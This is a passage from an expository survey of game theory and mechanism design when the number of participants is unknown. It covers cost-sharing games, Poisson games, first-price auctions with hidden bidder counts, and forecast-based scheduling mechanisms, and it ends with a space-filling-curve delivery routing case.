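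The set-cover game, in which customers choose service centres, separates the effects of budget balance from those of not knowing who is present. Suppose there are 100 types of customer, each type has a private centre that costs 1, and everyone can also use a shared centre that costs 1. If 100 customers draw their types at random, about 63 types appear. It is an equilibrium for all of them to use their private centres, because anyone who moved alone to the shared centre would pay 1. The total cost is then about 63 times the optimum, and telling the customers who is present would not help.

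| Price of anarchy for n types of customer | Multicast | Set cover |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-balanced, customers know who is present | Constant | Order n |
| Budget-balanced, customers know only the distribution | At least order √n | At least order n |
| Balanced only in equilibrium, customers know only the distribution | Constant | Order log n, unless there are extremely many centres |

The last set-cover result enforces the fixed assignments of Grandoni and colleagues. When all centres cost the same, posted prices can achieve the same result. The operator picks centres with the greedy algorithm and prices each one at its cost divided by its expected number of users, as on the master tree. Centres picked earlier have lower prices, so customers choose the centre assigned to them. When costs differ, Christodoulou and colleagues need prices that depend on the customer's type, and they leave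 open whether anonymous prices could do as well.

The operator must know the distribution to set any of these prices. Suppose a centre costs 1 and serves a single type of customer. The operator faces 10,000 customers and sets the price at 0.01. If the customers are spread evenly over 10,000 types, the centre recovers less than 2 percent of its cost when anyone uses it. If they all belong to the type it serves, it collects 100 times its cost. Raising the price to reduce the shortfall would increase the overcharge, and lowering it would do the reverse.

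### What being present reveals

In these examples, the number of potential customers is known. When it is random, participants can learn something about it from the fact that they are taking part.

Milchtaich, in *Random-Player Games*, gives an example in which a game has either one player or a million identical players, with equal probability. An outside observer gives even odds. But a player who finds themselves in the game should think it a million times more likely that they are in the large one, because it has a million times as many places to fill. In general, if the game has n players with probability γ_n and the average number is λ, a player who is present should believe that there are n in total with probability

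p_n = n·γ_n / λ.

This formula assumes that players are drawn independently from one population, however many there are. It implies that if the number of players has mean λ and variance σ², a participant expects to meet λ − 1 + σ²/λ others.

| Number of players, average 10 | Others that a participant expects |
|---|---|
| Always 10 | 9 |
| 20 potential players, each active with probability one half | 9.5 |
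| Poisson | 10 |
| Geometric, starting from zero | 20 |

In the Poisson row, the probabilities are γ_n = e^(−λ)·λ^n/n!, so a participant's chance of meeting m others is (m + 1)·γ_(m+1)/λ = γ_m. A participant therefore has the same belief about the number of other players as an outsider has about the total number. Roger Myerson called this property environmental equivalence. Only the Poisson distribution has it, because the two beliefs match only if n·γ_n = λ·γ_(n−1) for every n ≥ 1, and only the Poisson probabilities satisfy this equation.

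Myerson's *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* combines this with a second property, that the numbers of players who take different actions are independent. If a Poisson number of drivers with mean 10 each choose between two roads by tossing a coin, each road gets an independent Poisson number with mean 5. If there were exactly 10 drivers, seven on one road would mean three on the other. A player in a Poisson game can therefore work out the expected travel time on each road separately.

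Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) prove in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* that a game in which many players each take part independently with a small probability approaches a Poisson game as the probabilities shrink. They also report that counts of cars on a Dublin road, taken every Thursday morning for two years, look roughly Poisson. The approximation would be poor for customers who arrive in groups, and the sampling proof for rankings has the same weakness.

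Replacing a random number of players with its average can mislead, even in a Poisson game. Suppose contestants spend money to win a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. If two contestants know they are the only ones, they spend a total of 0.50 in equilibrium. If the number of contestants is Poisson with mean two, expected total spending is only 0.37, partly because a contestant who turns out to be alone didn't need to spend much. In *A note on Poisson contests*, Kahana and Klunover prove that expected total spending is lower with a Poisson number of contestants than with a known number equal to its mean, provided the mean is at least two and extra spending doesn't bring increasing returns.

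### Bidding against a random number of rivals

In a second-price auction, it is best for bidders to bid their true value however many rivals they have. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders bid below their value, but closer to it when they have more rivals. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and there are n bidders, a bidder with value v bids v·(n − 1)/n.

Suppose the number is hidden. Let F(v) be the probability that a rival's value is below v, and let p_n be a bidder's belief that there are n bidders, including themselves. If bids rise with values, a bidder with value v wins with probability

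G(v) = Σ p_n · F(v)^(n−1).

A slightly higher value is worth more to a bidder only when they win, so their expected profit rises with v at the rate G(v). If there is no reserve price, a bidder with value 0 has no profit. Adding up the increases gives (v − b(v))·G(v) = ∫G(x)dx, where b(v) is the bid and the integral runs from 0 to v. When n is known, the same argument gives (v − b_n(v))·F(v)^(n−1) = ∫F(x)^(n−1)dx. Multiplying this by p_n, summing over n and comparing the two results gives

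b(v) = Σ w_n · b_n(v), where w_n = p_n · F(v)^(n−1) / G(v).

The bid is therefore a weighted average of the bids the bidder would make if the number of bidders were known. The weight w_n is the probability that there are n bidders, given that this bidder wins. Suppose an auction is equally likely to have 2 or 10 bidders, and values are uniform. A bidder should then believe that there are 10 with probability 5/6, because the larger auction has five times as many bidders.

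| Value | Bid against 1 known rival | Bid against 9 known rivals | Chance of only 1 rival, given a win | Bid when the number is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 98% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 32% | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 17% | 0.83 |

A bidder with value 0.5 bids almost as if there were only one rival, even though nine are much more likely, because against nine rivals they would nearly always lose, and the size of a losing bid doesn't matter.

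*Auctions with a stochastic number of bidders* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987) extends the standard revenue equivalence theorem to auctions in which bidders don't know how many others are bidding. If bidders are risk-neutral and their values are independent, hiding the number of bidders doesn't change the seller's average revenue, which is 0.576 in the example either way.

Hiding the number of bidders raises revenue when bidders dislike risk, at least if they tolerate more risk as they get richer. *Not Knowing the Competition* explains this as insurance, since risk-averse bidders bid fairly high in case many rivals have entered, even if they expect few. Suppose each bidder in the example values a profit of x at √x. A first-price auction then earns 0.653 on average if the seller announces the number and 0.681 if the seller hides it. A second-price auction still earns 0.576.

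The weighted average is also unreliable when the item is worth the same to everybody and each bidder has only an estimate of its value. Winning is then usually bad news, because it suggests that the others had lower estimates. But someone who wins with a low bid may have had few rivals, an effect that Lauermann and Speit (2023) call a "winner's blessing" in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*. They show that bidders with different estimates may then make the same bid, and that no equilibrium exists if the expected number of rivals is large and bids can be any amount.

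### Lit and dark auctions

Zeng (2026), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, calls a mechanism lit if it reveals the number of players before they act, and dark if it conceals that number. In principle, a designer loses nothing by choosing a dark mechanism. If a lit auction works well for every number of bidders, the designer can instead ask bidders for their values and calculate the result the lit auction would have produced. If honesty is best for every possible number of bidders, it is also best for a bidder who doesn't know the number. But honesty can be best for that bidder without being best for every number, because a dark mechanism only needs it to be best on average.

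The choice between showing and hiding the number of bidders matters when participants can invent bidders. Suppose a lit first-price auction has two real bidders with uniform values, and the seller adds a fake one who bids next to nothing. The real bidders think they are competing against two others, so they raise their bids from half their value to two thirds. Expected revenue rises from 0.33 to 0.44. In a dark first-price auction, the fake bidder has no effect, because nobody sees the number and the winner pays their own bid. Hiding the number would not protect a second-price auction from a seller who can see the bids, since the seller could raise the price by adding a fake bid just below the highest one.

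Buyers can use fake bidders too. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid whether they win or lose, and buyers with low values bid less when they see more rivals. A buyer can therefore add a fake bidder, at no cost, to make some of these rivals bid less.

Zeng proves that, for regular value distributions and a number of buyers with no upper limit, no revenue-maximising lit auction can deter both the buyers and the seller from placing fake bids if the seller can see the real buyers' values first. If the seller knows only the distribution of values, a second-price auction with Myerson's reserve deters both sides. Among dark auctions, the first-price auction with the same reserve is essentially the only one that maximises revenue, never leaves a participant worse off than staying away, and deters both sides even when the seller sees the values.

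A seller who can see the values and must reveal the number of buyers can remove the temptation to submit fake bids by posting a fixed price. Zeng shows that this is the best lit mechanism under a slightly stronger definition of safety from the seller's fake bids. If values are uniform and the number of buyers is Poisson with mean five, the best fixed price is about 0.70 and earns 0.54 on average, compared with 0.63 for the dark first-price auction. The seller therefore loses 14 percent of revenue by revealing the number when buyers need protection from a seller who can see their values.

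### Planning for the largest possible crowd

Bidders who use a weighted average need probabilities to calculate it. In *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz consider players who have no such probabilities. They call this a pre-Bayesian game, which is a Bayesian game without the probability distribution. In a safety-level equilibrium, each player takes the others' strategies as given and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost.

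The main example is a set of roads, or other resources, that slow down as more people use them. All players know that at most n of them will take part. The worst case for each player is that all n take part, so everyone acts as if n players were certain to be there. If every road gets strictly slower with each extra user, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy.

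This pessimism can make everyone better off. Suppose the first of two roads takes k minutes when k drivers use it, and the second takes k + 4 minutes. Ten drivers turn up, and each chooses a road at random, using the equilibrium probabilities for the number of drivers they plan for.

| Number the ten drivers plan for | Chance of taking the first road | Average journey in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 7.50 |
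| 19 | 61% | 7.28 |
| 100 | 52% | 7.43 |

Drivers who know how many others are on the roads overuse the first road, because they ignore the delay they cause to others. Drivers who expect a bigger crowd spread out more. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that, when delays rise linearly and there are enough drivers to use every road, not knowing the number never increases anyone's travel time, and reduces it unless all the roads are equally fast when empty. The best bound for k drivers is n = 2k − 1. Each driver then counts the expected delay from the k − 1 others twice, once for themselves and once for the people they slow down, as a planner would.

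An organiser who knows the number of drivers should therefore keep it secret to shorten journeys. If the drivers' costs are payments to the organiser, however, announcing the number brings in more money. *Two-terminal routing games with unknown active players* (2009) covers routes made of several links, again with linear costs.

The same caution spreads people out in cost sharing too, but there it is expensive, because they should be sharing links rather than avoiding each other as they would on crowded roads. Under a ranking or equal splitting, the worst case for a customer is that nobody else comes and they have to pay for everything. Every customer who plans for this takes their own cheapest path to the root. In the hub example, they would all buy direct links for 1, even if they knew that anyone else who came would go to the hub.

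Other worst-case rules are less extreme. Hyafil and Boutilier proposed that players minimise their largest possible regret, the gap between their cost and what the best action would have cost. Suppose the other customers in the hub example all go to the hub and split its cost equally. A customer who joins them has a regret of at most 0.01, while one who buys a direct link could have a regret of nearly 0.99. A customer who minimises the largest regret would therefore almost always go to the hub. Ashlagi and colleagues define a third kind of equilibrium that uses the ratio of the two costs instead of the gap, as in competitive analysis, and prove that it exists under similar conditions.

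### What participants have to believe

These solution concepts differ in how much participants need to know about each other.

| Solution concept | What each participant must know about the others |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Who is present and what they will choose |
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | The probability of each possible set of participants, and how each type will choose |
| Equilibrium of a Poisson game | The average number of each type, and how each type will choose |
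| Safety-level equilibrium | Who might be present and how they would choose, without probabilities |
| Dominant strategies | Nothing |

Safety-level equilibrium requires players to predict correctly what everyone who comes will do, even though they need no probabilities for who will come. A cautious newcomer has no obvious way to make that prediction. The Bayesian results are also fragile, because they assume that the operator and all the customers agree on one distribution. In the hub example, customers might leave the bad equilibrium if they overestimated how often their neighbours were present, or move from a good one to the bad one if they underestimated it.

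Dominant strategies avoid both problems, so a designer who can get them without giving up too much should usually prefer them. In a second-price auction without a reserve, neither the bidders nor the seller needs to know the distribution. With posted prices in the network, the operator has to forecast instead of the customers. If the forecast is wrong, customers still follow the planned paths, but the operator's budget does not balance and the plan may not suit the customers who are actually present.

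## Probabilities, known users and forecasts in cost-sharing games

Posted prices in the network game require the operator to know how likely each user is to appear. Other mechanisms need less information, such as the names of two users who are certain to take part, or a guess at how many will come. Most of the proofs concern scheduling games, in which each user picks one machine for a job and the users of a machine share its cost. We can think of the machines as parallel links between one start and one destination, so users' locations don't matter. But a machine's cost depends on how many people use it, so the cheapest assignment can change completely when one more user joins. The users know who else is present, but the operator does not.

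### What a universal rule can guarantee

Suppose each extra user of a machine adds at least as much to its cost as the one before (convex costs). Without knowing which machines exist, the operator can rank the users and charge each one the amount they add to the cost of serving the higher-ranked users on the same machine. Users then choose machines as a greedy algorithm for the cheapest assignment would, so every equilibrium is optimal.

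If each extra user adds less cost than the one before (strictly concave costs), putting everyone on one machine is cheapest, but the best machine depends on the number of users. In *Cost-Sharing Methods for Scheduling Games under Uncertainty*, Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and Sgouritsa give a universal rule that still makes every equilibrium optimal. The highest-ranked user on a machine pays its full cost if another machine could serve the same number of users more cheaply. Otherwise, that user pays what a single user would pay on the cheapest machine, and the others split the rest equally, each paying less than the highest-ranked user. If two machines were in use, the lower-ranked of their two top users could therefore save money by joining the other machine.

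An oblivious rule can't do this. Suppose 100 users have 100 machines that cost about 1 per user. In equilibrium nobody pays more than 1, because anyone who did could move to an empty machine. Now add a machine that costs about 1 in total for any number of users. The charges on the old machines stay the same, and moving alone to the new one would cost at least 1, so the old assignment is still an equilibrium, with 100 times the optimal cost.

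If some machines have convex costs and others concave costs, Christodoulou and colleagues achieve a ratio of at most 2 by overcharging (collecting more than a machine costs). The extra charges count towards the users' cost, while the optimum is still computed from the original costs. A small example shows why some loss is unavoidable. The first machine costs 1 for any number of users, and the second costs 0.366 for one user and 2 more for each additional user. If two users come, they should share the first machine, for a total of 1. But one of them would pay at least 0.50 there, so that user prefers the second machine, and the total rises to 1.366. The operator can prevent this by charging 0.50 for the second machine, but then a user who comes alone pays 0.50 instead of 0.366, which is again 1.366 times the optimum.

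*Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games* shows that the ratio is also 1 for convex or strictly concave costs in series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. But if users start from different places, the ratio grows at least as fast as √n for convex costs too, even with overcharging.

### Machines with limited room

Even in scheduling games, the guarantees fail for machines with a fixed cost and a limit on the number of users. Suppose there are 100 single-user machines that cost 1 each, and a shared machine that costs 1 and has room for 100. If 200 users come, every machine must be full, and a stable rule has an equilibrium where this happens. If only the 100 users of the single-user machines come, they still don't want to move to each other's machines, because the cost shares under a universal rule can't depend on who is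 absent. Moving alone to the shared machine would cost 1, the same as they already pay. So they stay where they are and pay 100 in total, although sharing one machine would cost them only 1.

A budget-balanced rule therefore can't guarantee a ratio better than proportional to n, the number of users, but its ratio is never worse than n. If users are not in the cheapest assignment, some machine has fewer users than it would in that assignment, and anyone could move there and pay at most the whole optimal cost.

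Overcharging helps only up to a point. Suppose the shared machine costs 10 instead of 1. If the operator raises the price of more than half the single-user machines to 10 or more, 200 users pay over 500 for an assignment that costs 110. Otherwise, at least 50 of the single-user machines still cost less than 10. If only the users of those machines come, they stay on them and pay at least 50 in total, although the shared machine could serve them all for 10. The ratio is at least 5 in both cases, and Christodoulou and colleagues show that it grows with √n in larger versions of this example.

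With two machines, a budget-balanced rule can guarantee a ratio of 2 for any costs that never fall as users are added. The highest-ranked user pays for one machine and the lowest-ranked user pays for the other. This rule is outside the generalized weighted Shapley family, but it always has an equilibrium because it needs to work only for two machines.

### An assignment that never moves anyone

In their 2021 work on priors, Gkatzelis and colleagues aim for a more stable assignment, because the best one can change so much with the number of users. They use an online algorithm that places users one at a time and never moves them.

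The algorithm tries budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, in units of the smallest possible cost. For each budget, it finds the largest number of users the machines could serve for less, and the cheapest assignment for that number. It fills the machines to the levels in the first assignment, then tops them up to the levels in the next, and so on. If it has reached the budget 2^k, it has spent less than 2 + 4 + … + 2^k, which is below 2^(k+1). The optimal cost is at least 2^(k−1), because the previous budget was not enough. The competitive ratio is therefore below 4.

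For example, suppose a small machine costs 1 and has room for 4 users, a medium one costs 2 and has room for 8, and a large one costs 15 and has room for 20. The algorithm fills them in that order.

| Users | Machines in the cheapest assignment | Its cost | Algorithm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Small | 1 | 1 |
| 5–8 | Medium | 2 | 3 |
| 9–12 | Small and medium | 3 | 3 |
| 13–20 | Large | 15 | 18 |
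| 21–24 | Small and large | 16 | 18 |
| 25–28 | Medium and large | 17 | 18 |
| 29–32 | All three | 18 | 18 |

The operator still has to make users choose this assignment without knowing how many there are.

### Two users who enforce the assignment

Gkatzelis and colleagues assume the operator knows that two particular people, called enforcers, will come, while an adversary may choose everyone else, called regular users. In the simplest version, each machine has a fixed cost and room for at least four users. Let c_j be the cost of machine j, and Z_j the total cost of machine j and all the machines the algorithm fills before it. In the example, the values of Z_j are 1, 3 and 18.

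| Who uses machine j | Charge |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked regular user, if there is spare room or an enforcer is there | Z_j |
| Highest-ranked regular user, if the machine is full and has no enforcer | c_j |
| Other regular users, if the machine is not over its limit | Nothing |
| Regular users, if the machine is over its limit | Unlimited |
| Both enforcers with at least one regular user, within the limit | A tiny fee, lower on later machines |
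| One enforcer without the other, if the machine is over its limit | The same tiny fee |
| Enforcers in all other cases | Z_j |

Suppose 15 users come and all choose the large machine. This is the cheapest assignment, but the highest-ranked regular user pays 18 there, could pay 1 on the small machine, and therefore switches. In equilibrium, the small and medium machines are full, and the two enforcers share the large one with one regular user. The regular users pay 1 + 2 + 18 = 21 in total, or 1.4 times the optimum.

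The enforcers matter when a later machine is full of regular users while an earlier one has room. The top user on the full machine pays only c_j, which may be less than the charge on the earlier machine, so the regular users may have no reason to leave. But the enforcers' fee is lower on later machines, so an enforcer gains by joining the full machine. This puts the machine over its limit, and the regular users leave to avoid the unlimited charge. The operator could charge Z_j on full machines too, but with many full machines these overcharges would add up.

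This scheme would need more than one enforcer. To keep a single enforcer from moving to an earlier machine and overfilling it, the operator would have to charge them almost nothing on the last machine in use, however few people were there. But if the enforcer were alone on that machine, there would be no one else to pay for it.

The full theorem gives a constant price of anarchy whenever one more user multiplies a machine's cost by at most a constant. Polynomial and exponential costs meet this condition. The mechanism rounds costs up so that they change only every four users, and treats each step as a separate machine with limited capacity. If a machine's cost doubles with each additional user, the rounding raises it by a factor of at most 8.

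This does not contradict the √n limit, whose proof uses machines with room for only one user. That proof also assumes that overcharges depend only on how many people use a machine. Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that their mechanism makes overcharges also depend on who those people are, so some of the improvement may come from this rather than from knowing two users. The mechanism also relies on enforcers switching machines to save a tiny amount, which real users might not bother to do.

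### Enforcers who may not come

If users arrive independently with known probabilities, the operator can name many potential enforcers so that at least three are likely to arrive. Three are needed because the adjusted rule lets up to two enforcers stay on a machine for free. If d ≥ 3 enforcers arrive, the users pay at most d + 3 times the algorithm's cost. If fewer than three arrive, the users may pay as much as n times that cost, where n is the number of users.

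Naming too few enforcers is therefore risky, and naming too many adds overcharges. Gkatzelis and colleagues choose how many to name so that about 3·ln ñ enforcers come on average, where ñ is the expected number of users. This gives an expected ratio of order log ñ.

Suppose there are 10,000 registered users, each present with probability 1 percent. The operator names 1,377 enforcers. Typically about 14 of them come, and the chance that fewer than three come is about 1 in 9,000. The average cost is at most 17 times the algorithm's cost, or about 67 times the optimum. With a million expected users, the bound rises only to about 177 times the optimum. Both bounds apply to machines whose costs already change in steps of at least four users.

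The logarithm in this bound comes from protecting against the possibility that enforcers are absent. An operator could perhaps avoid it by employing two enforcers of its own. Under the theorem's condition on costs, these two extra jobs would raise the optimum by at most a constant factor, so the constant guarantee would still hold.

The sampling protocol for networks has a constant bound under independent activation. This bound applies to a ratio of expectations for links with fixed costs, while the bound for machines applies to an expected ratio and covers a much wider range of costs, so we can't conclude that networks are easier than machines.

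### A forecast of the number of users

In their 2022 work on predictions, Gkatzelis and colleagues give the operator a forecast n̂ of the number of users, with no assumption about its accuracy. If the forecast is off by δ = |n − n̂|, the price of anarchy is at most

min{4(δ + 1), 4n}.

The consistency is therefore 4 and the robustness is 4n. The theorem holds for any costs that never fall as users are added, including the costs that lead to the √n limit, on any series-parallel network where all users have the same start and destination.

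A simple mechanism computes the cheapest assignment for n̂ users and fines anyone who departs from it. Its ratio is 1 if the forecast is right, but can be much higher if even one fewer user comes. Suppose machine A costs 1 for up to 99 users and a million for more, while machine B costs 100 for any number. For a forecast of 100 users, the cheapest assignment puts everyone on B. If only 99 come, the fines keep them off A, and they pay at least 100 when using A would have cost 1.

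Instead, the mechanism uses an extended version of the online algorithm to set a limit for each machine, 99 for A and 1 for B. Each user beyond a limit adds a penalty slightly larger than the total cost of the algorithm's assignment for n̂ users. If 99 come, they all use A and pay 1. If 100 come, they pay 101 instead of the optimal 100.

If more users arrive than forecast, some of them pay penalties. With 110 users, ten are over the limits and each pays just over 101, so the total is about 1,111. This is 11 times the optimum, although the forecast was only 9 percent too low. A plain ranking without penalties would have cost 101. Penalties help on networks like the one with 100 single-user machines, where a plain ranking can cost 100 times the optimum and a correct forecast of 100 users brings the cost down to 1.

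The proof shows why the bound grows with δ. In equilibrium, at most δ users are outside the assignment that the algorithm would have made for the actual number of users (or for the forecast number, if the forecast was too low). Each of these users pays at most the algorithm's total cost for the actual number, and all the other users together pay at most that much. The total is therefore at most δ + 1 times the algorithm's cost, and the algorithm's cost is at most 4 times the optimum.

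This method doesn't extend to all networks. Gkatzelis and colleagues describe a network with four points, in which a lone user should take a route through the middle that costs 3. If the costs grow steeply enough, adding a second user then raises the total to at least a million, whereas putting the two on separate routes would have cost 2,002. An online algorithm that never moves anyone must therefore do badly for either one user or two.

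### A forecast of where customers will be

In the multicast game, customers start from different places, so the operator needs a forecast of their locations as well as their number. Gkatzelis and colleagues build a minimum spanning tree from the forecast points and rank the points by walking round it. The sampling protocol ranks points in the same way but builds its tree from a random sample. Every other point in the network takes the rank of the nearest forecast point, with ties in any order.

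To measure the error, match some or all of the actual customers to forecast points. Several customers may share one point. D is the total distance between the matched customers and their forecast points, and δ is the number of customers and forecast points left unmatched. The price of anarchy is at most

4 + 6D/OPT + log δ,

and never more than order log n. (The logarithms leave out constant factors, and the last term disappears when δ is zero.) The bound holds for every possible matching, so we can use the one that makes it smallest.

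The first two terms come from the bills of the matched customers. Each could connect to the previous customer through their own forecast point and then the previous customer's. The segments between customers and their forecast points add up to at most 2D. The segments between forecast points follow the walk, which costs at most twice the spanning tree, and the tree costs at most 2·OPT + 2D. The total is therefore at most 4·OPT + 6D. Unmatched forecast points break the tree into pieces, and the first customer in each piece may pay more. The greedy bound covers these customers and the unmatched customers.

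Suppose 10,000 customers come, and the cheapest network for them costs 10,000. Five customers are in unexpected places, nobody comes to five of the forecast points, and the other customers are a total distance of 1,000 from their forecast points. Then 6D/OPT is 0.6. In the explicit form of the greedy bound, the ten mismatches add at most 2·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11), or about 4.0. The ratio is at most 8.6, compared with 17.6 for an arbitrary ranking. With 100 customers, an arbitrary ranking already guarantees a ratio of at most 8.4, so with the same errors the proof would show no benefit from the forecast.

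A single large forecast error raises the bound only a little. If one customer appears 5,000 away from their forecast point, counting that distance would add 3 to the bound, but leaving the customer and the forecast point unmatched adds only about 0.3.

This error measure comes from *Online Graph Algorithms with Predictions* by Azar, Panigrahi and Touitou (2021), except that they match each forecast point to at most one customer. They study a planner who buys links as customers arrive. They keep the cost within order log δ times the optimum, plus order D, and show that this bound is the best possible. The planner can't safely buy a tree for the whole forecast at the start, because many of the forecast customers may never come. Instead, each time its spending on actual customers doubles, it buys connections for as many forecast points as a similar budget allows. The network operator has an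 easier task, because it only uses the tree to work out a ranking and doesn't have to pay for it.

### When a perfect plan is too fragile

*Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) studies traffic on parallel roads. Each of the many drivers has a negligible effect, and a road with x units of traffic takes ax + b minutes. The operator has a forecast of total traffic and can add delays or tolls, which count towards the drivers' cost. Without intervention, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3.

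They require a consistency of exactly 1, so that drivers choose the optimal routes at no extra charge when the forecast is right. Let L be the longest travel time on any road in the optimal plan for the forecast traffic. As soon as the traffic on a road exceeds its planned level, the cost of using that road must jump to at least L, or drivers on the slowest road would switch to it. The mechanism MinCharge raises the cost to exactly L. It has a robustness of 2, and no mechanism with a consistency of 1 can do better.

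The proof uses two roads like these. With x units of traffic, the first takes x minutes and the second takes 2x + 1.94. For a forecast of 1 unit, the optimal plan puts 0.99 on the first road and 0.01 on the second, so the second road takes 1.96 minutes. If slightly more traffic comes than forecast, the first road's travel time jumps to 1.96 minutes for everyone.

| Actual traffic | No intervention | MinCharge | Error-tolerant version |
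|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.0003 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just above 1.00 | 1.0003 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 1.005 | 1.79 | 1.01 |
| Just above 1.10 | 1.005 | 1.79 | 1.97 |

All the figures are ratios to the optimum, and the error-tolerant version, explained below, has a tolerance of 0.10. On these roads, MinCharge saves 0.03 percent when the forecast is right and nearly doubles the drivers' cost when the forecast is slightly too low. It is much more useful on other roads. If the first road takes x minutes and the second always takes 1, then without intervention one unit of traffic costs a third more than the optimum. MinCharge removes this loss when the forecast is right, and when the forecast is too low, drivers are no worse off than without intervention.

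Forecasts that are too high are generally safer because the ratio then never exceeds 4/3, so an operator who is unsure should guess high. The error-tolerant version makes the jump larger, so that some unexpected traffic takes the slower roads before anyone triggers the jump. Within the tolerance, the ratio rises smoothly from 1. Beyond it, the guarantee can be worse than 2, and for two roads with times x and ax + b the guarantee is the larger of 2 and 1 + a.

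### Forecasts compared with distributions

These proofs assume that the distribution is right about how often each user comes and that users decide independently. A forecast removes the need for independence, but it has to be nearly right about which users come on a particular day.

An operator who knows the distribution can also use the expected number of users as a forecast. The table compares the resulting bounds on the expected ratio for machines whose costs change in steps of at least four users, when each registered user has a 1 percent chance of coming.

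| Expected users | Budget-balanced ranking | Average used as a forecast | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 36 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 322 | 122 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,180 | 177 |

The forecast gives the better bound for 100 users, and the enforcers give the better bound for the larger numbers. The forecast's typical error grows with the square root of the number of users, and the bound of Gkatzelis and colleagues depends on the absolute error, not the percentage error. The enforcers' bound grows only logarithmically, but it depends more on independence. If all the enforcers work for one company and it closes for the day, the cost can rise to n times the algorithm's cost, where n is the number of users.

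In the multicast game, one ranking can benefit from both kinds of information. Suppose the operator uses last month's customer list as the forecast. If customers come independently and with the same probabilities as last month, the sampling proof keeps the ratio of expectations at or below 8, even if few of the same people return. If most of them do return, the forecast bound also applies to that month's ratio, and this bound approaches 4 as the errors shrink. The greedy bound holds even if the list is misleading in every way.

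## Evidence from deployed routes, simulations and laboratory auctions

In the early 1980s, a meal-delivery service in Atlanta began planning its rounds with a master tour, on which drivers skip addresses with no delivery. John Bartholdi and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the system and reported the results in *A Minimal Technology Routing System for Meals on Wheels* (1983). Other researchers have simulated methods for building networks and planning routes, or have watched people bid in laboratory auctions. Such evidence is useful because a method may usually perform far better than its proven limit.

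### A delivery route kept on cards

*Meals on Wheels* (Kara, 2024) describes the Atlanta service of that name, which brings meals to people who can't shop or cook for themselves. Four part-time drivers each took 40 to 50 meals to 30 to 40 addresses between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The client list changed by about 14 percent a month, because most clients were elderly or ill. At that rate, about half the list would be new after five months. The manager was overworked and had no money for routing. The drivers' routes overlapped, so they saw each other on their rounds.

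*Crinkly Curves* (Hayes, 2013) explains the new method, which needed only a map, a few pages of printed tables and two Rolodex card files. The manager read each client's coordinates off the map, looked up the corresponding index number in the tables, and wrote it on the client's card. Sorting the cards by number gave the delivery order. When a client joins or leaves, the manager adds or removes one card, and nobody else's number changes. The sorted cards are also easy to divide among however many drivers come to work.

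An address's index number is its position along a space-filling curve that covers the whole map. Bartholdi and colleagues used Wacław Sierpiński's curve, but the numbering is easier to see on David Hilbert's. Hilbert's curve passes through the four quarters of a square map in turn, numbered 0 to 3, then does the same inside each quarter, and so on. An address numbered 0.213 is in quarter 2 of the map, quarter 1 of that quarter, and quarter 3 of that smaller one. Addresses whose numbers begin with the same digits are therefore close together. The drivers took the shortest way from each address to the next rather than following the curve's bends.

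The system served more than 200 delivery points, though Kara's figures imply somewhat fewer. It cost less than $50 and shortened average travel times by 13 percent compared with the service's earlier routes. The size of that saving depends on how bad the earlier routes were, and some of it may have come from giving each driver a separate area. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the curve's effect from that of other changes. It also can't test a worst-case bound, since clients were not joining or leaving in order to make the route perform badly.

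The case is better evidence that a universal plan can be practical. One busy person could keep the system up to date without a computer, and *A Routing System Based on Spacefilling Curves* uses a case study to show how to build one in a day. *Heuristics Based on Spacefilling Curves for Combinatorial Problems in Euclidean Space* attributes the methods' simplicity and speed to their ignoring specific distance measures. The drawback is that a river between two addresses doesn't change their numbers, even if the nearest bridge is a long detour away.

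### Why the average is far below the worst case

Hayes reports that, for randomly placed addresses, the method's tours are on average about 25 percent longer than the shortest possible tour. If the Atlanta routes were also 25 percent above the optimum, the earlier routes would have been about 44 percent above it. This is a rough guess, because clients in a city are not spread at random and travel time differs from distance.

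The logarithmic worst-case bound for such tours is tight for Sierpiński's curve, up to a constant factor, as *An Improved Upper Bound for the Universal TSP on the Grid* notes. Steele, in *Seedlings in the Theory of Shortest Paths*, gives an explicit version for curves that spend equal time in equal areas. Suppose that points of a unit square whose index numbers differ by s are never more than c√s apart. The route through n stops is then at most

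1 + πc² + 2c² · ln n

times as long as the shortest one. Opposite corners of the square are √2 apart and their numbers differ by at most 1, so c² can't be less than 2. For 200 stops, the bound is therefore at least 28, while the average ratio for random stops is about 1.25.

The same property of the curve explains why random stops are much easier. If the index numbers of consecutive stops differ by s₁, s₂ and so on, the route is no longer than c·(√s₁ + √s₂ + …). The differences add up to at most 1, so this sum is largest when they are all equal, and the route is never longer than c√n. When stops are spread at random over the square, the shortest route also grows in proportion to √n, as Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved in 1959, so the ratio of the two lengths stays bounded as n grows.

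A bad case needs many stops that the best route connects over an unusually short distance, such as stops close to a line that the curve keeps crossing. A service whose clients all live along one road might come closer to this than one whose clients are spread over a county.

### Simulated networks with predicted customers

Xu and Moseley (2022), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Steiner Tree*, study a planner who must connect customers to a network as they arrive, and who starts with a predicted list of them. The number of real customers missing from the list, η, measures the error. (The list is as long as the number who come.)

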